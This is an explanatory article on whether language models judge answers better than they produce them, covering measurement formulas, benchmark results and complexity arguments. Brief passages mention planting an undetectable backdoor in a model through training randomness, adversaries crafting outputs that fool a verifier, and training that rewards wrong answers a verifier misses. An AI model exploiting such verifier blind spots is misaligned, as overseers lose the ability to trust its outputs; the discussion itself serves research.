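# The generation-verification gap in trained models: whether judging answers is learned before producing them

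## Producing an answer, judging an answer, and why the order matters

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, can both produce answers to questions and judge answers it is given. The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them. It is positive when the model is better at judging.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) illustrates such a gap with the fact that Oasis played its first gig at a club named the Boardwalk. A model may name the club when asked where Oasis first played, yet fail to name the band when asked who played a first gig at the Boardwalk. The second question is backward because it starts from what the source text mentioned later and asks for what it mentioned first. When backward questions were posed as multiple choice, with the right answer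 among three wrong ones, models no longer did worse on them than on forward questions. The model had stored the link between band and club, but could not get from the club to the band's name when it had to produce the answer itself.

People have the same trouble with their own memories. Psychologists describe the tip-of-the-tongue state and the "feeling of knowing", in which someone who cannot recall an answer correctly predicts that they would recognise it. Calderon and colleagues draw the parallel but do not claim that language models work the way human memory does.

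Generation is producing an answer to a question or task, and verification is judging whether a given answer is correct. The answer being judged is called a candidate, and it may come from the same model, another model, or a person. An evaluator is any part of a system that scores candidates. This is a broader idea than verification, because an evaluator can score a candidate without labelling it correct or incorrect, as a chess program does when it assigns a number to each position it considers.

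### What training leaves behind

A language model is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers (weights) that together turn a piece of text into a prediction. Developers set the weights in stages. In pre-training, they run the network over billions or trillions of examples and have it predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) at every point in a text. The network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, compares those probabilities with the token that actually followed and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. After weeks or months of this, the network can continue text fluently.

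Fine-tuning then repeats this training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole answers and receives a reward for the good ones. The reward may be based on human preferences or on an automatic check of the result, which is practical in mathematics and programming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to these later stages and to extra computation when the model is used.

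None of these steps requires asking the model to judge an answer. The standard comes from outside the model, as the next word of the real text, the sample answer or the reward. Some developers do train models to judge, but even when they don't, the training text presumably includes many examples of judging, such as marked exams, corrections and arguments about who was right.

It also has its probabilities, and those already amount to a ranking. The probability that a model gives a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the light of the question and of the tokens before it:

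P(answer | question) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Anyone with access to these numbers can compute the product for any candidate, including one the model would practically never write. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) build on this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A language model is a probability distribution over texts, so it can be used as a classifier by counting texts above a chosen probability as valid and the rest as errors. They argue that producing valid text is in a sense harder than this sorting, because a model that reliably avoids errors has implicitly sorted every text it could have produced. Their argument is statistical and leaves out how much computation is needed.

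A model's probabilities can rank answers poorly. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Google's Gemma 2 9B was asked which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus and the reference answer is "Volvo Buses", but BMW makes an engine that is also called B58. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012, and "Volvo Buses" almost zero, and "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 sampled answers. *Inside-Out* scores a ranking by pairing each correct candidate with each wrong one and counting how often the correct one ranks higher. Here, two correct and four wrong candidates made eight pairs, and the probabilities put three of them in the right order.

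They then showed the model each candidate, asked whether it was correct, and used the probability of the word "True" as the score. This score ordered five of the eight pairs correctly. "Volvo Buses" rose sharply to 0.980, level with the wrong answer "BMW Group". A probe, a small classifier trained to predict correctness from the network's internal activations, ordered all eight pairs correctly. The same model therefore produced three scores of very different quality on one question, and whether it "could judge" the answer depends on which score counts as its judgement.

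Probability is an odd way to judge answers because it measures how likely a text is, which mixes correctness with length, wording and the popularity of a mistake. It also drives generation, so the model tends to produce the candidates that rank high. Using probability as the evaluator therefore leaves little room for a gap between generation and verification. A small gap remains because the usual ways of generating an answer choose one token at a time. Suppose the most likely first token has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has 0.5, while another first token has 0.4 and a continuation with 0.9. A model that always takes the most likely next token writes the first answer, which has probability 0.30, and misses the second, which has 0.36.

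The gap between judging and producing answers can be wider when an answer's score is the change in its probability. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses scorers that rate an answer by how far training has moved its probability from that of a reference model. Suppose a right answer starts with a probability of one in a million and a wrong one with a probability of one in a hundred, and training triples the first and leaves the second unchanged. The right answer now scores higher, but the model still writes it only three times in a million. The paper proves more generally that such a scorer can separate right answers from wrong ones while the chance of producing a right answer grows by no more than a constant factor.

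### Cheaper, earlier, more reliable

People who say that judging an answer is easier than producing one may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often treated as evidence for another.

People who say that checking an answer is easier than producing one may mean that checking takes less computation. That is a claim about the task, and whether it is true doesn't depend on neural networks. Checking a completed Sudoku grid only requires reading its rows, columns and boxes, while solving the puzzle may require trying many possibilities and backing out of most of them.

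The claim that judging comes before producing may mean that a model learns to check answers earlier in training than it learns to produce them. Testing this requires evaluating the same model repeatedly as it learns, because a finished model can't show which ability came first. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) does this with invented facts, such as the claim that something called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari.

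Or they may mean that, at a given moment, a model judges answers correctly more often than it produces correct ones. This is the easiest version to test, but also the easiest to misread, because random guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right and almost none of the questions that ask for a name. Comparing the raw percentages can therefore make a model look better at judging than at answering even when it isn't.

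The amount of computation a task takes doesn't determine when a model learns it. A network trained on a million solved Sudoku grids and no faulty ones might be bad at spotting faults, even though spotting them takes little computation. Stating a capital city and confirming one both take little computation, yet a model could still learn to confirm first. An ability that appears early can also fall behind later, so the stronger ability in the finished model may be the one that appeared second. If checking takes little computation, a small circuit could do it, but this is at most a reason to expect a model to learn it early, because the training data may never have rewarded such a circuit.

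### Facts, computations and matters of taste

The answers also vary with the kind of task. Davidson and colleagues divide generation-verification gaps into three classes by what the model verifies, how cleanly one can measure success, and how directly one can trace the ability to particular training data.

Davidson and colleagues describe factual gaps, such as the Oasis example, as a difference between recall and recognition, like remembering a name versus picking it from a list. Cognitive scientists have studied this contrast for decades. Facts are the best place to study which ability comes first, because answers are right or wrong and the relevant training data are identifiable sentences that an experimenter can write and count. Factual questions involve little computation, so any advantage for judging comes from something else, perhaps that a verdict can be a single "true" or "false"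 while an answer is a string of tokens, any of which can be wrong.

Computational gaps arise in mathematics, programming and puzzles, where checking a solution may take far fewer steps than finding one. Davidson and colleagues trace this to the distinction between P, the problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP, the problems whose solutions it can check quickly. They write that finding is "provably harder" for many problems, but this is an overstatement for the best-known examples, since nobody has proved that P and NP differ. Success on these tasks is as easy to measure as success on factual questions. The training data behind it is hard to identify, because skill at a procedure seems to draw on many scattered examples, so it is hard to control when a model learns the skill in an experiment.

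Many people can see that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant without being able to write it or explain what makes it brilliant. This kind of gap in taste is hard to measure objectively, because claiming that a model judges prose better than it writes it requires an independent standard for both. In practice that standard is human readers, who disagree with one another.

Real tasks mix the classes. Someone proving a theorem has to remember a lemma, work through the steps and sense which of two routes is more promising, so a single figure for the gap on mathematics may average quite different gaps.

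### Search, and the part that judges

The order of learning matters most for search, a process that considers several options before choosing one. Search has four parts: a proposer generates options, a model of consequences predicts where each would lead, an evaluator scores the results, and a selection step uses the scores to choose one.

Game-playing programs have all four in plain view. AlphaZero, which DeepMind built for Go, chess and shogi, has a network that proposes promising moves and estimates how well the game will go from a given position. The rules of the game supply the consequences: given a position and a legal move, the program computes the next position exactly. Its successor MuZero does without the rules, and as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, it learns a network that predicts the next state and reward inside a representation of its own. The evaluator in MuZero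 is a value function. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) defines it as the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

v ≈ E[u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …]

Here u₁, u₂ and so on are the coming rewards and γ is a discount factor. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) describes the surrounding search loop. Each simulation follows a tree of possible moves until it reaches an untried move, then adds the resulting state to the tree with its predicted reward, value and likely next moves. After a fixed number of simulations, the program chooses a move based on how often it visited each first move.

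Engineers wrote that loop, so training only had to fill in the parts, and the evaluator could start out useless and improve while the loop was already running. In learned search, training itself produces the process that proposes options, scores them and picks one. This can take place in a model's written reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. One model immediately answers "sugar cube" and then forces each line to fit. Another, which reasons in writing first, proposes a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, works out how each would match the lines, and chooses the coffee bean. It writes that the pencil and the candle "seem to fit well", but then gives reasons why they do not. It still chooses correctly, so the sentence that looks like the judgement may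 not have determined the choice.

Learned search can also happen inside a network, with nothing written down. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented within the system. A bottle cap is not an optimizer by this definition, because it keeps water in a bottle very well without searching for anything. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets a similar test for planning in a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The network must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. Both definitions require an evaluator, but they don't require that anyone can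 get its judgments by asking for them.

Gradient descent builds by small changes, and it favours those that improve performance straight away. Whether it can assemble a search in this way, a question Hubinger and colleagues discuss under the name of reachability, depends partly on what is there before the search begins. A little arithmetic shows the evaluator's share in this. Let a network get a question right with probability p, let it make two independent attempts, and let an evaluator pick the right one with probability q whenever exactly one is right. Accuracy then changes by

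2p(1 − p)(q − ½)

With p = 0.4 and an evaluator that performs at chance (q = 0.5), a second attempt does not improve accuracy. It adds almost five percentage points at q = 0.6 and about nineteen at q = 0.9. If training had already formed an evaluator for some other purpose, a second attempt would be useful as soon as the model began making one. Without such an evaluator, the second attempt wastes computation, and if the evaluator is worse than chance, it lowers accuracy.

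## How the gap is measured

Suppose a model writes many answers to a question and then judges each one, accepting 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Most measures of the generation-verification gap combine these two acceptance rates with the share of all its answers that are correct. They do so in different ways, so one measure can be positive and another negative for the same model and the same verdicts.

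### Accuracy before and after filtering

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much accuracy rises when a verifier filters a model's answers, and calls this rise the generation-verification gap. Other researchers use that name for other quantities, so "selection gain" is a clearer term.

Let J(f) be the average accuracy of a generator f, the model that writes the answers. A verifier scores each answer y to a question x, and a weight w turns the score into a new probability for that answer:

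f_new(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) × w(score of y)

selection gain = J(f_new) − J(f)

In the simplest case, the weight is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, so the rejected answers are removed and the others keep their relative probabilities. The generator and the verifier may be the same model or different models.

Their example is a school maths problem. Weng earns $12 an hour for babysitting and worked 50 minutes, so she earned $10. A model writes five answers. Three are $10, one is $6, and one is $8 after adding a $2 bonus that the question never mentions. Accuracy before filtering is 60%. The verifier accepts two of the correct answers and the one with the bonus. Accuracy after filtering is two out of three, or 66.7%, so the selection gain is 6.7 percentage points.

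This verifier gives the right verdict on only three answers out of five, or 60%, which is the same as the model's accuracy at answering. Subtracting one percentage from the other would show no gap, even though the filter helps.

A generator that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point, and its few remaining errors are probably subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gain, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement and then averages over questions:

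relative gain = average of (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

On Weng's question this is 6.7 points out of a possible 40, or about 17%. Both gains are computed before any retraining. A model that trains on its own filtered answers may also learn the answer format the test requires, which would raise its score without improving its judging.

### When filtering helps

Let p be the share of a model's answers to a question that are correct, a the acceptance rate for correct answers and b the acceptance rate for wrong ones. Out of all its answers, a share pa is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)b is wrong and accepted. So

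accuracy after filtering = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Subtracting p and collecting terms gives

selection gain = p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The denominator, the share of answers the verifier accepts, is positive unless the verifier rejects them all. The factor p(1 − p) is positive unless the answers are all correct or all wrong. The gain therefore has the same sign as a − b, so filtering helps exactly when the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. Song and colleagues state more generally that, for weights of any size, the gain is positive if weight and correctness are positively correlated among the generator's answers.

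Odds make the arithmetic easier, because filtering multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a/b. The verifier with acceptance rates of 80% and 40% doubles them. If the generator is right 30% of the time, the odds go from 3:7 to 6:7, and accuracy rises to about 46%. If it is right 90% of the time, the odds go from 9:1 to 18:1, and accuracy rises to about 94.7%.

A verifier that accepts 10% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones would improve the accuracy of accepted answers as much as one that accepts 80% and 40%, since both double the odds that an accepted answer is correct. On an even mix of correct and wrong candidates, the stricter verifier would give the right verdict only 52.5% of the time, against 70% for the other. The model would also have to write eight times as many answers to get the same number accepted by the stricter verifier.

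The formula applies to each question separately, so filtering can help only on questions where the model gives both correct and wrong answers. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time because it always gets three questions in ten right and never gets the other seven. Filtering then gains nothing, even with a perfect verifier. The same happens if the model always writes its single most likely answer, a case that Song and colleagues mention. A selection gain of zero can therefore come from a poor verifier or from a generator whose answers to each question are all right or all wrong.

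The two-attempt formula from the previous section is a special case. If the verifier accepts one of two answers and rejects the other, the model takes the accepted one, and if both get the same verdict it picks at random. As long as the verdicts on the two answers are independent, the chance of picking the right one when exactly one is right is

q = ½ + (a − b)/2

For a verifier that accepts a = 80% of correct answers and b = 40% of wrong ones, q = ½ + (a − b)/2 = 0.7. The gain from a second attempt, 2p(1 − p)(q − ½), therefore equals p(1 − p)(a − b), which is again positive when a > b. For the generator that is right 30% of the time, the gain is 8.4 percentage points, about half the gain from using the same verifier on a large pool of answers.

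### Scoring the verdicts themselves

The alternative is to score the verdicts directly, which Davidson and colleagues do with one extra parameter, α, the share of wrong candidates among those that a user asks the model to check. Verdict accuracy is

(1 − α) × a + α × (1 − b)

and they subtract from it the larger of α and 1 − α. That is the accuracy a verifier would get by giving the same verdict every time. If only one candidate in ten is wrong, accepting everything is right 90% of the time, so a useful verifier has to do better than 90%.

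The 80/40 verifier, which accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, is right 70% of the time on an even mix, for a corrected score of +20 points. If 70% of the candidates are wrong, as with the weaker generator, it is right 66% of the time, four points worse than rejecting everything. If 10% are wrong, it is right 78% of the time, 12 points worse than accepting everything. It beats a constant verdict only when between a quarter and two thirds of the candidates are wrong. Yet for any mix, the answers it accepts have better odds of being correct than the candidates as a whole. Rejecting everything would be more accurate on the weaker generator's answers, but it would leave none to choose from.

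When a model judges its own answers, Davidson and colleagues set α to the model's error rate and subtract its accuracy at producing answers from its accuracy at judging them. The table applies this and the other measures to the 80/40 verifier.

| Measure | Generator right 30% of the time | Generator right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after filtering | 46.2% | 94.7% |
| Selection gain | +16.2 points | +4.7 points |
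| Relative gain | 23% | 47% |
| Verdict accuracy | 66% | 78% |
| Verdict accuracy minus generation accuracy | +36 points | −12 points |
| Verdict accuracy minus best constant verdict | −4 points | −12 points |

In the last column, with the stronger generator, the model's verdict accuracy is 12 points lower than its generation accuracy, yet judging still improves its answers. This is a counterexample to Davidson and colleagues' claim that, when a model draws several answers per question, the difference between the two accuracies measures how much the verifier improves on the generator. The difference does measure improvement on yes-or-no questions, where rejecting an answer leaves only one alternative. If the model reverses every answer it rejects, its new accuracy equals its verdict accuracy. Reversing helps only if the verifier rejects more wrong answers than correct ones, which is hard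 when nine answers in ten are correct.

The relative gain doubles between the two columns although the verifier hasn't changed. Song and colleagues found that with some verdict formats the relative gain rises steadily with pre-training compute, while the absolute gain does not. The relative gain would rise somewhat even if larger models judged no better, because the same acceptance rates close a larger share of the remaining room for improvement when the generator is stronger.

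### Allowing for guesses

Guessing gets half of all verdicts right but almost no open questions, so the two raw scores start from different floors. Davidson and colleagues subtract the floor but do not rescale what is left. On an even mix, a perfect verifier therefore scores 0.5, while a perfect generator scores 1, and the two scores are still not on the same scale. A standard correction divides by the room above chance:

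corrected score = (s − c) / (1 − c)

Here s is the raw score and c is the score from guessing, which is ½ for a verdict and ¼ for a choice among four options. If a model either knows a fact or guesses at random, the corrected score is the share of facts it knows.

Correcting for chance changes the results for commercial models. Davidson and colleagues tested six of them on closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers, and reported the gap without this correction. The table gives their averages over the three subjects. The last column is a separate calculation of how accurately a model would judge answers if it knew only the facts it can produce and flipped a coin on the rest.

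| Model | Produces the answer | Verdicts right | Reported gap | Verdicts right if it guessed on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | +28 | 72.5% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 63% | +33 | 65% |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 39% | +39 | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | +18 | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | +20 | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | +31 | 68% |

For five of the six models, guessing accounts for the reported gap to within two points. Davidson and colleagues conclude that distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, widens the gap. The raw gap does widen, but a model that knows less also has more questions on which a lucky guess can raise its verification score but not its generation score.

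Some real gaps don't show up in the averages. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gives the right score half the time, accepts 80% of correct scores and rejects 88% of wrong ones. Its verdict accuracy is therefore 84%, compared with 75% for a model that knew half the scores and guessed its verdicts on the rest. The gap that Davidson and colleagues found while models were learning invented facts also remains after correcting for guessing, since verification could be well above chance when generation was still near zero.

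GPT 5.4 Nano has the largest reported gap but is the worst verifier, accepting 49% of correct statements and 71% of wrong ones. Using it to filter answers from a generator that is right 30% of the time would lower accuracy to about 23%. Its score for producing answers is also low, partly because it refuses many questions. It never refuses to give a verdict, so the gap also reflects the developer's choice about when the model should decline.

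A verifier that rates wrong answers above correct ones still carries information, because its verdicts can be reversed. Song and colleagues point out that a small set of labeled answers is enough to detect this and adjust the weights. A negative selection gain can therefore mean that the verifier's signal is present but has the wrong sign.

### Agreement between answers and verdicts

An older line of work leaves truth out of the measure and tests whether a model agrees with itself. In September 2023 ChatGPT answered 15 when someone asked it for 7 + 8, and "False" when someone asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, start from examples like this one. The obvious measure is the share of its own answers that a model accepts:

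naive consistency = pa + (1 − p)b

Measuring consistency as the share of a generator's answers that the verifier accepts has two faults. A model that always says "correct" gets a perfect score, and a flawless verifier paired with a generator that is right 30% of the time would accept only 30% of the answers, and so would look very inconsistent.

Li and colleagues use two remedies, depending on the task. In arithmetic, for example, they ask the model for either a correct or a deliberately incorrect answer, and count its later verdict on that answer as consistent if it matches the request. In trivia, the model writes one correct and one misleading answer, then has to pick the correct one when shown both in random order. A model that always gives the same reply now scores about 50%.

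In tests of models from mid-2023, GPT-4 averaged 75.8% consistency, GPT-3.5 79.1% and Alpaca-30B, a much weaker open model, 59.9%. GPT-4's consistency varied widely by task. It was 95.3% on trivia, 62.0% when the model had to change one number in an equation to reach a given total, and 52.0% when it had to identify which of two personas a text expressed.

A model can be consistent and still be wrong. For example, one of the trivia questions asks for Bruce Willis's real first name, which is Walter. A model that offered "John" as the correct answer and "Walter" as the misleading one, and then picked "John", would count as consistent. A low score also doesn't show the direction of the gap, because either the answers or the verdicts could be at fault.

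Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, object that testing a model only on its own favourite answers misses most of the disagreement. They want the verdicts and the generator's probabilities to line up over all the candidates, including those the model would rarely write. For each candidate they compute two log-odds:

generator: log [P(answer) / (1 − P(answer))]

verifier: log [P(Yes) / P(No)]

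For long answers, P(answer) is the probability of the first token only. The two scores are then correlated across all questions and candidates, on a scale where 100 means the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 means there is no linear relation.

Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, shows both kinds of disagreement. It answers yes when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, but gives "mammal" a low probability as the end of "A poodle is a kind of". Its most likely word after "Olives are a kind of" is "fruit", but it answers no when asked whether olives are fruit. On a set of such category questions, the correlation was 76.4. Part of that figure reflects accuracy, since a good generator and a good verifier will both rank correct candidates above wrong ones. The correlation was 54.8 among correct candidates alone and 45.1 among wrong ones.

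Consistency and correlation can move in opposite directions. Rodriguez and colleagues used Li and colleagues' method of training a model on cases where its answer and its verdict agree. On a test of synonyms in context, Gemma's consistency rose from 41.5% to 93.4% while the correlation fell from 58.4 to 55.0. They say this suggests that consistency gives too narrow a view. But they compute consistency as the share of "Yes" verdicts, a version Li and colleagues had discarded, so the increase may largely come from the model saying "Yes" more often regardless of the answer.

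Their own method, RankAlign, takes pairs of candidates that the generator gives clearly different probabilities and trains the model to make "Yes" more likely for the one the generator ranks higher. The correlation rose by 31.8 points on average, and their abstract describes this as closing the gap by 31.8%. On the category questions, the correlation rose from 76.4 to 94.2.

The verdicts did not become correspondingly more accurate. On the same questions, the chance that a correct candidate scored higher than a wrong one fell slightly, from 97.0% to 93.5%. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on trivia, the correlation among correct answers rose from 19.3 to 65.4, while the share of correct answers that the model accepted fell from 64.3% to zero. Both can happen because shifting every score by the same amount does not change the correlation, so the model could still rank the candidates after it had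 stopped accepting any of them. Generation can also get worse, since the same weights serve both tasks. Rodriguez and colleagues describe the overall loss of accuracy as mild, but on trivia Gemma's mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct answer always comes first and near 0 if it is far down the list, fell from 0.53 to 0.10.

Closing the gap in this sense can reduce the gain from selecting among a model's answers. If the model's verdicts ranked candidates exactly as its own probabilities do, filtering could only push it towards the answers it already gave the highest probability. To correct mistakes that the generator makes with high probability, the verifier has to rank candidates differently.

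### Where the candidates come from, and how the question is put

Acceptance rates also depend on the candidate answers. Davidson and colleagues note that a model can rule out "Banana" as the capital of France far more easily than "London". They tested this with the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly ranking of songs. The wrong candidate was either a random song from the top ten or the song that held the same rank in a nearby week. Models rejected the song from a nearby week less often, and the difference was largest when the weeks were adjacent. An experimenter can therefore raise or lower a model's verification score by choosing different wrong answers.

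When the model generates the candidate answers itself, the experimenter doesn't choose them, and the wrong ones are mistakes that were probable enough under the model to be sampled. These are presumably harder for it to reject than errors made up at random, so a model that verifies well on a benchmark with invented wrong answers may do much worse at filtering its own.

The gain also changes with the generator when the verifier stays the same. Song and colleagues had Alibaba's Qwen-2 7B judge answers to grade-school maths problems from four models of the same family, including itself. This raised accuracy by 13.4 points for the smallest model (0.5 billion weights), 11.8 for the next smallest, 4.7 for Qwen-2 7B itself, and 1.0 for the largest (72 billion weights). They attribute the decline to better generators making errors that are harder to detect, though better generators also leave less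 room for improvement.

The way a model is asked for a verdict can reverse the sign of the measured gap. Song and colleagues compared several formats, including one that scores an answer by the probability of "Correct" as a share of the combined probability of "Correct" and "Incorrect". In another, the model reasons in writing before giving a verdict or a mark out of ten, and in a third, answers compete in pairs in a knockout tournament. Qwen-1.5 14B answered 63.9% of the maths problems correctly. Keeping only the 20% of its answers with the highest probability of "Correct" lowered its accuracy by 5.6 points, while written reasoning with a yes-or-no verdict raised it by 1.8 and a five-round tournament by 3.2. For the 32-billion version, the tournament lowered accuracy by 1.0 point and written reasoning raised it by 3.1, so the best format also varies by model.

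The cut-off also affects the measured gap. Llama-3.1 8B gained 4.7 points when the filter kept the top 30% of answers to each question by the probability of "Correct", but lost 2.3 when it kept every answer above a fixed probability of 0.7. Song and colleagues report results at the cut-offs that worked best, which tends to overstate the verifier's ability. They also found that the scores a 7-billion-parameter model gave the same answers under different formats were only weakly correlated, at between 0.18 and 0.39. Keeping only the answers that passed several formats gave better results.

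Extra reasoning can make a model accept more answers without making it much better at telling correct ones from wrong ones. When Davidson and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT 5.4 Mini from low to medium, its acceptance rate rose from 71% to 91% for correct statements and from 46% to 57% for wrong ones. Its verdict accuracy rose by four points, and the reported gap rose by a similar amount. The model hardly improved as a filter, because its acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by about 1.5 at low effort and 1.6 at medium. For their invented facts, the researchers countered this bias towards yes by asking both whether each answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, so that a model that always replies "True" gets half of the questions wrong.

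## Why judging can take less than producing, and where it does not

A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network of points that visits every point exactly once and returns to its start. A program can check a proposed route through 20 points with a count and 20 lookups, confirming that the route lists each point once and that a line joins each point to the next and the last to the first. Finding a route can be much harder. There are 19!/2 ways to arrange 20 points in a ring, about 61 million billion. Some methods are much faster than trying them all, but on the worst networks, every known method that always succeeds takes time that grows exponentially with the number of points.

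A quick method for finding Hamiltonian cycles would give a quick method for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. This belief is the best theoretical reason to expect judging to take less than producing, but it applies less widely than people often assume.

The belief that finding a cycle through every point is harder than checking one concerns the hardest networks. If every point in a network of three or more points has lines to at least half of the network's points, such a cycle always exists and a simple procedure finds it. A model given mostly easy cases might find answers about as readily as it checks them.

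The check is also quick only because the route itself is the evidence. If the candidate is just "yes, this network has a Hamiltonian cycle", nobody knows how to judge it without looking for one. Many of the candidates that language models are given to judge are bare answers like this. A verifier can substitute a proposed root back into an equation, but if the candidate is "17" and the question asks how many arrangements satisfy some condition, the verifier may have to count them again. When a question has a single right answer, judging takes at most a little more work than producing, because the verifier can always work out the answer and compare, but it may not take any less.

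Search adds a further difficulty, because an evaluator often has to score unfinished candidates. Deciding whether a half-built route can still become a Hamiltonian cycle is as hard as finding a cycle. A program that could decide this quickly and perfectly could build a route one point at a time, trying the remaining points at each step and keeping one that leaves a cycle possible. For 20 points that takes at most 190 verdicts. The program would therefore find cycles quickly too, so if finding cycles is hard, no such program exists. Rough judges of partial answers can exist, such as the value estimates in game-playing programs.

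### Programs that halt

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the usual intuition that verification is easier comes from looking only at NP. Problems belong to NP because their solutions are easy to check, so the intuition amounts to "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation".

His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running. This is trivial, since a program that prints a single word and stops will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly judge, for every program, whether it halts.

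Commenters on the post replied that the two tasks are not matched. One gave the example of making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can do this by making a twelve-inch pile, but judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches takes very precise instruments. The producer can choose an easy case, while the judge has to handle any pile presented. The commenter argued that in practice the judge can reject a borderline pile and ask for a taller one, and can likewise reject any program that doesn't obviously halt.

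Wentworth answered that this works badly against an adversary, who looks for programs that seem obviously fine to the judge but are not. On software security, the commenter conceded that confirming that code has no vulnerability is much harder than writing secure code, but said that confirming a specific, correctly described vulnerability is usually easy. Wentworth replied that people would mostly not notice the cases where even this is hard, so not having seen any proves little. The commenter's best answer was that software has a ground truth, because someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can prove it by carrying out the attack.

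Another reply was that "verify", in the theory of NP, means checking a proof. Whoever submits a program should also submit an argument that it halts, which can be checked mechanically if it is detailed enough. The same approach works for another example from the thread. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but confirming that the result is a product of exactly two primes is very hard without the factors and easy with them. In both cases, the producer knew something that the program or number alone leaves out.

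When the proof has to be found as well, producing is again harder than judging. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato compare finding true statements about a program's behaviour with checking statements that someone else supplies. They prove limits on both tasks in the spirit of Turing's result, and formalize the common belief that finding is harder.

The halting example refutes the general claim that judging is easier than producing. Its relevance to a trained model depends on where the candidate answers come from. A model that filters its own answers has to catch its own ordinary mistakes, which nobody chose to deceive it. But if developers reward the model for answers that a verifier accepts, training also favours wrong answers that the verifier fails to catch.

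### Evaluation in everyday work

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI (work on making AI systems do what people intend), argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that "evaluation is easier than generation" is a very general property, and he gives examples from outside mathematics. Spectators can see who is winning a football match they could never play in. Buyers can compare two smartphones they could not build, and employers can assess work in much less time than it takes to do.

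His most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more, and reviewing it takes about 12. When the conference gave the same papers to two committees, they agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have agreed 62.5% of the time, so 77% is about two fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Reviewing still gives a real signal for roughly a hundredth of the effort of writing, but agreement doesn't show that the decisions were correct, because both committees could make the same mistake.

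Leike also lists exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether a string of data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Buyers can't judge nutritional supplements without laboratory equipment, and he observes that low-quality products often flood such markets.

The claim seems to need two conditions, both of which Leike raises. The first is that nobody built the candidates to deceive the evaluator. He mentions that someone who controls only the randomness used in training can plant a flaw in a model that a reviewer who doesn't know the trick would miss. The second is that the evaluator can learn from the world. A programmer who can run a piece of code, for example, learns a lot about it with little effort. If the code is too dangerous to run, Leike thinks that rewriting it from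 scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it.

Many of Leike's everyday examples rely on the second condition. The scoreboard, the phone in the buyer's hand and the employee's results all supply information that the producer lacked when starting work. A language model that judges an answer by reading it gets no such information. He also says that chess positions can be hard to evaluate well, and an evaluator inside a search judges such positions.

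### Checking a chain link by link

Written reasoning lets a judge inspect each step, which a bare answer does not. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turn this into a complexity argument about transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They treat a deduction as a path through a graph whose points are states of the reasoning and whose arrows are valid inferences. Producing a deduction means finding a path from the premises to the conclusion, whereas judging one means checking that every step follows an arrow.

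A verifier can check all the steps at the same time, since no check depends on another, and then combine the results with a single "and". This puts the task in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of gates, which may include gates that detect whether most of their inputs are on. Earlier theoretical work showed that a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything in this class, given enough width.

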